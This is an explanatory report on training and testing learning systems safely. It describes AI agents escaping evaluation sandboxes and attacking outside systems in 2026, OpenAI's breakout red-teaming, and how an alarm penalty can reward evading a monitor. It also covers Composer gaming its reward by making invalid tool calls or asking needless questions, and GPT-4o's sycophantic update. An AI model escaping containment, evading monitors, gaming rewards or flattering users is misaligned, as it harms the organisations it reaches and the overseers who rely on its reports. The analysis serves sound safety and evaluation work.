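Laboratories use copies of real systems both for training, in which scores are used to change the model, and for evaluations, in which researchers only measure what it can do. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during evaluations. An outside evaluator's environment had an internet connection that should have been closed, and the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards so that the evaluator could measure their full abilities.

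The models had been told that they had no internet access. Anthropic's preliminary explanation is that when the models saw signs of the real internet, they may have interpreted them as part of the simulation. They would then have mistaken a live system for a copy, the reverse of what Cassano describes. Anthropic has not yet established how far the models recognised that the systems were real. It now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still forbids access if someone misconfigures the environment and makes the old statement false.

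### The pauses of 2026

Also in July, agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped a closed evaluation environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. This incident also happened during an evaluation, but OpenAI changed its training as well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller ones. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored.

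Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and had restarted most of its reinforcement learning by the end of August. Fortune (2026) notes that both companies named their training environments as a source of the problem. During the pause, Anthropic built a program that watches for escape attempts, and adapted it so that training would not reward the model for evading it. To see the danger, suppose a team subtracts a penalty λ whenever the monitor raises an alarm:

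r′ = r − λ · 1[alarm]

The model can raise r′ by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways that the monitor misses, and the formula rewards both equally.

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access during training after a configuration error, as *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

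During those days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet, and OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses they found. In a statement carried by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it also says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This assurance is fairly weak because it doesn't rule out routes that take some effort to exploit.

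In November OpenAI described a control that stops further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. As with the news app's rollback, most of the delay comes before anyone gives the order. OpenAI's August targets allowed 30 minutes to issue an alert and another 30 for staff to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the activity.

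### Training without the live web

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models on stored web pages and simulated sites, without live internet access. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access two weeks earlier, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

Closing the connection is difficult because thousands of researchers build and change these environments, and training needs many outside tools. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that separating data centres from the internet would practically require research teams to move into them. He doubted that the security gain would justify the burden on a company that did this alone. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that nobody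 outside OpenAI knows yet how well models trained this way will perform.

Stored pages could also make a task impossible to solve honestly if the page with the answer is missing. Anthropic found that impossible tasks contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. It tells evaluators to check that each task is solvable, because agents often look for another way to finish when they find their target offline. Training on stored pages needs the same check.

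### An argument before the run continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied it to developing models as well as releasing them. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard.

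For a training run, the argument would have to cover the rewards, the barrier and the monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the guidelines:

- People and agents check the training tasks, and the scoring penalises attempts to exploit them.
- Developers measure whether the model recognises tests, and set a level at which the run may not go on.
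- Automatic graders don't see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its intentions there.
- Records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the safety case, each with a veto. The run would pause automatically if staff didn't acknowledge a high-priority alarm in time. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. However, a research head with a veto still wants the model finished, unlike the editor in the news app's plan.

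The hardest part is showing that the layers don't fail together. Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal whether they do. Suppose the barrier, the monitor and the model's own good behaviour each fail in 1% of runs. If the failures were independent, all three would fail in one run in a million. But if one run in a thousand produces a model that recognises tests, evades the monitor and can get through the barrier, the risk that all three fail is at least a thousand times higher.

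Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the methods of safety engineering carry over to capable agents at all. Engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which it will operate. This is straightforward for a pump, but a capable agent may find connections its developers didn't know about, which would mean the boundary in the safety case was wrong from the start. This is a serious objection to treating a safety case as proof, but a weaker one to requiring it, since a team that has to draw the boundary may find some of those connections before the agent does.

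### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check some of the repairs. OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, and Brotli has since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. On 22 October, however, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system from a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

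A published safety case raises the same difficulty. *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) notes that outsiders cannot currently confirm that the tested system is the one in use, or that the transcripts are complete. Even complete transcripts may have limited value. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested.

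On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements giving four outside organisations access to some internal material. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

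OpenAI went further on 30 November and proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building each more powerful system, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. To set the limits, OpenAI suggests combining other evaluations with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. For a text of N pieces x₁ to x_N,

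perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but they come from its internal code and third parties can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. An agent could therefore get much better at escaping its sandbox without a matching drop in perplexity.

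## Trying a new policy on a small share of users

The news app's developers can copy its software but not its readers, so a new policy eventually has to choose messages for real people, however well it does on logs and simulators. The team can wait until there is little doubt about the policy from the logged data, or start early and limit the possible harm to readers.

### Waiting for the log

Jagerman and colleagues wait for the log. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm keeps two policies, one that chooses the messages and one that only learns. In the news app, it would run like this:

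1. Both policies start as copies of the baseline, and the log starts empty.
2. When it is time to send a user something, the app records her situation, draws an action from the policy in charge and records its propensity p.
3. The app sends the message, notes the reward r (1 if she opens it, 0 if not) and adds the record to the log.
4. It changes the learning policy's parameters w by η · (r/p) · ∇π_w(a|s). An opened message becomes more likely in similar situations, especially if the policy in charge seldom sends it. The constant η sets the size of the step.
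5. From the whole log, it estimates the value of both policies and puts a margin h around each estimate, using the Bernstein bound.
6. If V̂_new − h_new ≥ V̂_current + h_current, the learning policy takes charge. The app then returns to step 2 for the next user.

Suppose the learner has arrived at a policy that always sends the science message, which the baseline sent 10% of the time. The baseline's open rate is 5%. With 100,000 records, the upper end of the baseline's range is about 5.3%, and the lower end of the science policy's range reaches that only if its estimated open rate is at least about 6.0%. With 10 million records, an estimate of about 5.1% is enough.

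Comparing two separate ranges is stricter than necessary. A single bound on the difference between the estimates would lower the requirement at 100,000 records to about 5.7%.

Jagerman and colleagues limit the chance of deploying a worse policy to 10%, but this limit applies to each check separately, and the algorithm checks after every record. If each of 30 checks may fail 10% of the time, their proof puts no useful limit on the chance that at least one fails. Dividing the permitted error by the number of checks would make the guarantee cover all the checks together, and the margin grows only slowly as the permitted error shrinks. Even with 10 million checks, the required estimate at 10 million records would rise only from 5.1% to 5.2%.

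The proof also assumes that the learning policy was fixed before the data was collected, but the algorithm trains and evaluates the policy on the same records. A few lucky opens can therefore lead the policy to favor a message and then inflate the policy's score. The team can avoid this by training on half of the users and evaluating on the other half, but collecting enough data then takes roughly twice as long.

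These gaps did no visible damage in the experiments, where the algorithm never fell below the baseline. However, the experiments used simulated feedback, and the algorithm's caution sometimes kept it from improving. In one set of tests, simulated users clicked almost at random, on 40% of the irrelevant search results they saw and 60% of the best ones, and the algorithm never changed its policy in ten million rounds. On one of three datasets, this was the right decision, because the safe algorithm had a ranking score of 0.64, while an ordinary learner that explored immediately ended with 0.60. On the other two, the ordinary learner did better, with 0.40 against 0.32 and 0.72 against 0.69.

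A version without margins, which switches as soon as the new estimate is higher, was just as safe in every experiment and often faster. This is weak evidence for dropping the margins on a real platform. Jagerman and colleagues deliberately made their baselines weak by training them on 1% or 0.1% of the available data, which left a lot of room for improvement. A mature platform mostly compares policies that are nearly tied, so the higher estimate is often due to chance.

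The algorithm also switches every user to the new policy at once, as soon as the bounds allow it. All of them are then exposed to effects that a log of the old policy can't show, such as boredom after ten science messages in a row.

### Spending a budget of lost reward

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, let the learner explore from the start but limit its losses from exploring. They study a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. Earlier work required this only at one chosen date, so a method could lose a lot at first and make it up later.

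*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the constraint in this form, with a_b for the baseline's action:

r(a₁) + r(a₂) + … + r(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) · t · r(a_b), for every t

The number α is the share of the baseline's reward that the company is willing to lose. Each time the learner takes the baseline's action, it gets slightly more reward than the constraint requires, and the surplus lets it try other actions.

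Suppose α is 2% for the news app. A baseline message gets 0.05 opens on average and the constraint requires 0.049, so each baseline message adds 0.001 opens to the budget. An untried message might get no opens, which would use up 0.049 of the budget, so the app has to send 49 baseline messages for each untried one. A day of 10 million baseline messages adds 10,000 opens to the budget, enough for about 204,000 trials.

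*Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) describes the usual rule for using the budget. An ordinary exploring algorithm proposes an action, typically the one that could still turn out to be best. The app takes that action if the constraint allows and otherwise falls back on the baseline. Trials use less of the budget as results come in. Once the app is confident that a message gets at least 4% opens, another trial reduces the budget by at most 0.009, and at 4.9% or more it doesn't reduce the budget at all.

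A conservative bandit can try unfamiliar actions as soon as it has collected enough reward, whereas the Safe Exploration Algorithm has to wait until its bounds justify switching to a new policy. But conservative bandits are harder to use when the best action depends on the user. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) covers that case by assuming that the expected reward is a weighted sum of the user's features. Jagerman and colleagues wanted to compare the Safe Exploration Algorithm with this method but couldn't run the method on their data, because it has to solve an optimisation problem before every action.

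The guarantee also needs careful wording. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the learner actually collects, which works because it treats the baseline's reward as a known constant. The news app's baseline reward is not constant, because any reader may ignore any message. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* points out that no learner can guarantee it will never collect less than the baseline would have, because even the best possible policy can collect low rewards in some weeks by chance.

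A budget that accumulates can also grow large enough to permit a policy that serves every user badly. After a year of baseline messages, the news app would have saved 3.65 million opens, enough to send all 10 million users worthless messages for a week without breaking the constraint. The team should let old savings expire and count unsubscribes separately in the harm budget.

### From staff to everyone

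A conservative bandit spreads its trials across all users, whereas a staged rollout starts with the new policy making every decision for a small group and none for anyone else. The last column below assumes the worst rate in the news app's plan, with daily unsubscribes rising from 0.1% to 0.3%.

| Stage | People on the new policy | What the team can find out | Extra unsubscribes a day at the worst rate |
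|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 200 | Whether the right messages arrive and switching back works | Fewer than 1 |
| 1% | 100,000 | Whether the policy does obvious harm | 200 |
| 10% | 1 million | Whether it is slightly better or worse, and how new users and other chosen groups react | 2,000 |
| Half | 5 million | How large the effect is, also in small groups, and whether the servers cope | 10,000 |
| All | 10 million | Whether anything changes once nobody uses the old policy | 20,000 |

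Staff are good at finding faults, but their behavior is a poor guide to how often users will open messages. Very few staff will unsubscribe from their employer's app, and they already know the product and expect problems.

From the 1% stage on, the app should choose users at random. If it starts with one city or with the newest phones, the results may not apply to other users. At the 10% stage, it helps to compare users who have just been added to the test with those who were already in the 1%. If the new users open many more messages, the earlier users have probably lost interest, and the gain will shrink for everyone else too.

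The final stage removes the comparison group, so the team can compare the new policy only with past results. A drop in opens might then be due to the policy or to a quiet week for news.

Passing a stage means only that the team saw no problems in the metrics it checked. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in a small test of this kind, but the company withdrew it within days of the full release.

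### How many people a stage needs

To detect a difference d in a rate p, each group needs roughly

n = 16 · p(1 − p) / d²

people. The 16 reflects two conventions, a 5% chance of a false alarm when the policies are equally good and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference of size d.

Detecting a rise in opens from 5.0% to 5.1% takes about 760,000 people per group. With 100,000 per group, the smallest difference the team can reliably detect is about 0.28 percentage points, so the 1% stage is far too small to decide whether a typical improvement is real. A team that reads "no significant difference" as "no difference" will be wrong about many policies. With a million people per group, the team can reliably detect a difference of about 0.09 percentage points.

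At the 1% stage, the team can lower the limit from 0.28 to 0.20 points without exposing more users to the new policy, by comparing the 100,000 users on it with all 9.9 million still on the old one. With a comparison group that large, the limit depends almost entirely on the size of the small group.

Unsubscribes are rarer, but the team can combine several days of data. Detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.12% a day takes about 400,000 user-days per group, or four days with 100,000 people in each group. This works because a person unsubscribes only once. Combining days helps less with opens, because someone who opened Monday's message is more likely to open Tuesday's, so the second record adds less new information.

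Serious harms may be so rare that the team sees none. Suppose a message could lead a vulnerable reader to hurt herself, and nothing of the kind happens among 100,000 people. If the true probability per person is p, the chance of seeing no case among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 100,000 people, p is 3 in 100,000, so a test that finds no cases is still compatible with about 300 cases among 10 million users. To bring this down to ten cases, the team would need to test the policy on 3 million people, nearly a third of its users. The calculation assumes that the team hears of every case. If it hears of only one in ten, a test on 100,000 people with no reported cases is compatible with about 3,000 cases among the 10 million.

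Larger tests are therefore a poor way to guard against rare, serious harm. The team has to prevent the harm by forbidding certain actions, or look for warning signs that are more common than the harm, such as complaints or readers opening crisis stories at four in the morning.

### Looking every day

The sample sizes above apply only if the team looks at the result once, at the end. A team responsible for 100,000 readers is unlikely to want to wait that long. But if it checks every day and stops at the first significant difference, it will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time.

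Even when two policies are identical, the measured difference between them fluctuates as results arrive. With a single look at the 5% significance level, there is a one in twenty chance of a false alarm, and each further look adds another chance. The probability of at least one false alarm is about 14% with five evenly spaced looks, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty, and it approaches 100% if the test and the looks continue indefinitely. These probabilities would be higher if the looks were independent, but each one includes all the earlier data.

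If the team plans the number of looks at the data in advance, it can require stronger evidence at each one to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. With a single look, the difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors. With five looks, Pocock's method raises this threshold to 2.41 at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts at 4.56 and lowers the threshold to 2.04 by the last look, so stopping early requires very strong evidence, but the final threshold is only slightly higher than for a single look.

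Other sequential tests allow any number of looks. Suppose the news app's usual unsubscribe rate of 0.1% is well known, and the team wants to hear quickly if the new policy doubles it. For each user, the app divides the probability of what she did at a rate of 0.2% by its probability at 0.1%, and multiplies these ratios together:

Λ = Π_i P(user i's choice | 0.2%) / P(user i's choice | 0.1%)

Λ starts at 1. Each unsubscribe doubles it, and each user who stays multiplies it by 0.998/0.999, slightly less than 1. If the unsubscribe rate is still 0.1%, the average value of Λ stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check Λ after every user and stop when it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

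After a first day with 100,000 users, 149 unsubscribes would set off this alarm, almost the same number as in the team's stopping rule. But the alarm can also go off during the day. If the unsubscribe rate has really doubled, this happens on average after 8,000 to 9,000 users, or about two hours if the messages go out evenly around the clock.

The test works best for the size of rise the team designed it to detect. A rise to 0.12% would probably never trigger it, because Λ tends to fall unless the rate is above roughly 0.14%. A ratio that compares 0.12% with 0.1% would detect the smaller rise, but only after about 160,000 user-days. Teams can average several such ratios, which keeps the 5% limit but detects each size of rise a little more slowly.

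It makes sense to require stronger evidence to stop a test for success than to stop it for harm, because a false alarm about harm delays a launch, while a false success puts a useless policy in front of 10 million people. After a false success, the team will also overestimate the gain, because it stopped on a day when the results happened to look good.

### When one group changes the other

All of these calculations assume that a user's outcome depends only on the policy she gets. That assumption fails when a reader forwards a science story to a friend in the other group, or when two groups of shoppers compete for the last 40 pairs of shoes. If the new policy sells 30 pairs to its group and leaves 10 for the other, it appears to sell three times as many, but the store would still sell only 40 if everybody got the new policy.

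*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) defines what the team really wants to know, which it calls the global treatment effect:

GTE = J(everyone on the new policy) − J(everyone on the old policy)

An A/B test runs both policies at once, so it doesn't show how the platform would behave if every user had the new policy or every user had the old one. Its results can be misleading even if users never interact, because learning systems usually train on data from both groups.

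Suppose the old policy never sends science messages to students, who make up a fifth of readers, and retrains every night on data from all users, including those on the new policy. The new policy explores, and its data show that students open 8% of science messages but only 5% of others. Sending students science raises the overall open rate from 5.0% to 5.6%, but exploring lowers it by 0.1 points. If each policy ran alone, the new one would get 5.5% and the old one would stay at 5.0%, so the true effect is +0.5 points. In the test, however, the old policy trains on the new policy's data and soon sends science to students as well. It gets 5.6% without the loss from exploring, so the test shows an effect of −0.1 points and the team rejects the new policy.

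The error can also favour a bad policy. A new policy that never explores looks much better than an old one that does, because it trains on data from the old policy's exploration. After the full launch, that data is no longer collected, and the app fails to detect changes in readers' interests.

Brennan and Lin (2023), both at Google, call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. In a large A/B test on a recommender system with users around the world, they found that the bias affected the measured difference between the algorithms. They also simulated several designs meant to reduce the bias, and each helped to some extent but created its own problem.

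The most direct remedy is to give each policy its own training data. In a 1% test, though, the new model would learn from 100,000 people while the old one learned from 9.9 million, so a new model that needs a lot of data would look worse than it is. The team can make the comparison fair by training a fresh copy of the old model on another 100,000 people and comparing the new model with that copy. But this shows which policy is better with 1% of the data, and the order may change with all of it. Complete separation is also often infeasible, as *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* notes. In the news app, even a list of the most-read stories would carry information from one group to the other.

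If the problem is that users influence each other, the app can assign whole clusters, such as towns or circles of friends, to the same policy. Most forwarded stories then stay within one group. The price is precision, because people in a cluster resemble each other. With m people per cluster and a correlation ρ between them, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For towns of 1,000 readers and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 11, so a million readers give as much information as about 91,000 independent ones.

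A shop with limited stock can alternate instead, using the new policy for everyone on some days and the old one on others, in random order. The two policies then never draw on the same stock on the same day. But four weeks of alternating yield only 28 observations, however many customers the shop has, and Monday's policy still affects how people react on Tuesday. Discarding the first hours after each switch reduces the carryover from stock and traffic, but not from customers who stay annoyed. Both models also still train on shared data unless the team freezes them or stores their data separately.

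### Getting more out of the same test

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use off-policy weights to reduce the number of people an ordinary A/B test needs, which can be 760,000 per group. Users are assigned to groups as before, and only the analysis changes.

Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, starts from the users for whom both policies choose the same action. If the old and the new policy would both send a reader politics, her reaction adds noise to the comparison but no information about the difference. An ordinary A/B test counts her as much as anyone else. Jeunen gives every record a weight that depends on how differently the two policies would have acted. With q for the share of users on the new policy π,

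w = [π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)] / [q π(a|s) + (1 − q) π_b(a|s)]

and the estimated effect is the average of w(r − β), where β is a constant that reduces the noise. Konishi and *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* get there by different routes, but with equal groups and β = 0 all three formulas are the same.

Suppose each of the news app's two policies always makes the same choice for a given user, and the policies choose differently for 10% of users. Those users get a weight of 2 under the new policy and −2 under the old one, and everyone else gets a weight of 0. The variance falls to about a tenth, so the test needs 76,000 people per group instead of 760,000. To do this, the app has to log what both policies would have done for every user.

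*Exploiting Similarities* measured the savings in a simulation with ten actions and equal groups. The last column shows its savings factors applied to the news app's test for a rise from 5.0% to 5.1%.

| How alike the policies are | Variance falls by a factor of | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 19 | 40,000 |
| Moderately different | 2.8 | 275,000 |
| Very different | 1.13 | 670,000 |

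The top row can understate how many people a test needs, because similar policies usually also differ less in their results. If a small change to the policy raises opens by 0.02 points instead of 0.1, the test needs 25 times as many people, which more than cancels the reduction from weighting. Still, the weighted analysis of that test needs a million people per group, while an ordinary one would need 19 million, more than the app has.

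Konishi simulated A/B tests with records from the video app Kuaishou, in which 1,411 users had a known reaction to every one of 3,327 videos. An ordinary comparison of averages needed 350 to 400 records to reduce the chance of picking the worse policy to 5%. The weighted method needed 100 to 200, between a quarter and a half as many. It may save a similar proportion on a real platform, but these sample sizes won't apply there, because they were enough only for two policies that differed a lot.

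Jeunen also asks how to divide users between the policies. In one simulated case, the old policy chose a single safe action 95% of the time, while the new one spread half of its choices over 100 actions. The most precise split put 81% of users on the new policy and cut the variance by 18% compared with equal groups. That reduction doesn't justify exposing most users to a policy the team doesn't yet trust. The team should choose a split that fits its harm budget before trying to reduce variance.

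The savings shrink when the outcome depends on many decisions. If two policies have a 90% chance of agreeing about a user on any one day, they agree on all 30 days for only about 4% of users. In a simulation where users got bored, the most precise estimator in *Exploiting Similarities* did worse than the ordinary comparison over long sequences, because small errors in the estimated propensities multiplied. A more cautious version still beat the ordinary comparison, but by a smaller margin. These methods are therefore most useful for measuring same-day opens, and they help least with retention, where tests take longest.

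None of the three papers reports a live test, and *Exploiting Similarities* explicitly assumes that users don't affect each other, so the weights won't correct for shared stock or forwarded stories. A shorter test also reveals less about rare harms, because detecting them depends on how many people the team exposes, however well it analyses their clicks. If the news app can measure the effect on opens with 40,000 people and sees no serious harm among them, there could still be as many as 750 cases among 10 million.

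## Training on live users within hours

In a staged rollout, a team finishes training a policy before users see it, then may wait weeks for the result. Some companies instead release a new version several times a day and train the next one on people's reactions. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor does this with Composer, its coding model:

1. Cursor gives users the current version and records how they respond to its work.
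2. It collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) from these sessions and converts the users' responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust the model and makes the changes.
4. It runs the new version through test suites, including its own CursorBench, to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version, and users' work with it supplies the data for the next round.

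The whole cycle takes about five hours. Programmers supply the training data just by working. The automatic tests in step 4 are the only check between training and release that Jackson and colleagues describe.

### A reward for knowing when to stay quiet

Cursor first used this method for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

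Wrong suggestions distract programmers, so Tab has to learn when to show nothing. In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A policy that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and whether it leads to further suggestions.

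The news app could use the same method to keep its policy from always sending a message. If an opened message earned 0.95, an ignored one −0.05 and silence 0, the policy would send a message only when the chance of an open was above 5%. Someone would still have to decide how bad an ignored message is for the reader.

Jain reports that the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but rejected fewer. For example, if users had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, rejections would have fallen from 70 to 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model made. These are the company's own figures, without margins of error.

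The acceptance rate can also mislead. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on it could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many of the suggested characters programmers accept and keep.

### Why fresh data require frequent releases

Tab learns by a policy gradient, the type of method that YouTube's recommender used to make well-rewarded actions more likely. With θ for the model's adjustable numbers, the direction of improvement is

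∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π_θ(a|s) · R(s, a) ], with a drawn from π_θ

The average has to be over actions chosen by the current policy. Each update changes that policy, so the existing data now come from the previous version. Cursor has to release the new version to get data from it.

Reweighting the old records is an alternative, but it works badly for long outputs because the weights of the individual tokens multiply. If an update makes every token in a logged output 1% more likely, a 20-token suggestion has a weight of 1.01²⁰, or about 1.2, while a 500-token reply has a weight of about 145.

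Another reason to avoid old data, according to Jackson and colleagues, is that training on it may push a behaviour past the point where it helps. For example, if users disliked an old version's long replies, training on records from that version will keep rewarding shorter ones. The new version's replies may already be short enough, but the old records don't include users' reactions to them.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of training the video app Kuaishou's recommender, OneRec, on viewers' reactions, to test on live users whether the model's own data helps. One used only records from the older recommendation system, and the other mixed in records from OneRec itself, with about the same total number of records. The table shows changes in the main app relative to the first version of OneRec.

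| | Older system's records only | With OneRec's own records |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.17% | +0.23% |
| Time watching videos | +1.05% | +0.65% |
| Videos viewed | −0.90% | +0.72% |
| Likes | −0.19% | +2.90% |
| Comments | −4.98% | +6.39% |

The changes in time are small, but *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), which describes the first version, notes that a 0.1% increase in time spent in the app is statistically significant at Kuaishou. Most measures improved when the model learned from reactions to its own choices, although watching time rose less. This supports Cursor's reason for wanting on-policy data, but it doesn't show that data from five hours ago are better than data from yesterday, because the experiment varied which system the records came from, not their age.

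### Two ways around a penalty

In Cursor's A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the assistant's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the wait for a response) fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, test lengths or margins of error. Dissatisfied follow-ups could also fall because users gave up on the assistant.

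During training, Composer also found two ways to avoid penalties without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative reward.

Suppose a successful attempt earns 1, a failed one earns −1, and the chance of success is 20%. An attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call effectively earns 0. Training can make broken calls more likely even though those examples are discarded and never directly rewarded. Each penalty for a failed attempt makes attempts less likely, and the lost probability shifts to other outputs, including broken calls.

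This hack would show up as more invalid calls on hard tasks, though Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found it. They fixed it by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples. If an invalid call gets −1, the same as a failed attempt, a real attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

In the other hack, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too often, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour, but did not publish the new formula.

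One possible fix is to give each question a negative reward. If a kept edit scores 1, a rejected one −1 and a question 0, the model should ask whenever an edit has less than a 50% chance of being kept. If a question scores −0.3, it should ask only when that chance is below 35%.

In both hacks, the model could get a reward of zero by not doing what the user had asked. Tab also gets zero for doing nothing, which makes sense because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, whereas a Composer user is waiting for what they asked for.

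### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live users gives a model more opportunities to cheat, because it can exploit any flaw in how the company collects reactions and converts them into rewards. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, because real users have work to finish and will object.

The two examples support this only partly, because users can notice a fault without the reward reflecting it. A user whose task ended in a broken tool call could see that it had failed, but the learner never received that information because Cursor had discarded the record. Staff discovered the problem with the questions through monitoring, while the reward kept favouring them.

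The argument works best for faults that users notice quickly and dislike. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the edit crashes the program, the user will probably undo it by then. If the edit writes passwords to a log file, the user may keep it for months, and training will reward it as a success. Cursor expects future agents to work for hours before a user responds. Feedback will then arrive less often, but it may be more informative because the user will judge a finished result.

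Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition. This is correct, but a team still needs to find out whether its reward does capture what users want. Users may even reward a fault because they like it.

### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. As in Cursor's continuous loop, the reward came partly from users, but OpenAI trained the update on feedback collected earlier and released it as a single version, one of a handful of major updates in about a year.

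OpenAI's update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company had also changed other things, including how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. It believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. User feedback probably made this worse because it can favour agreeable answers. These are the company's early explanations, and it did not publish an experiment separating the causes.

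An invented example shows how changes can be harmless separately but not together. Someone asks about a bad business plan. The main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight u and the main reward has weight 1 − u, the flattering answer wins when

0.5(1 − u) + 0.9u > 0.8(1 − u) + 0.4u

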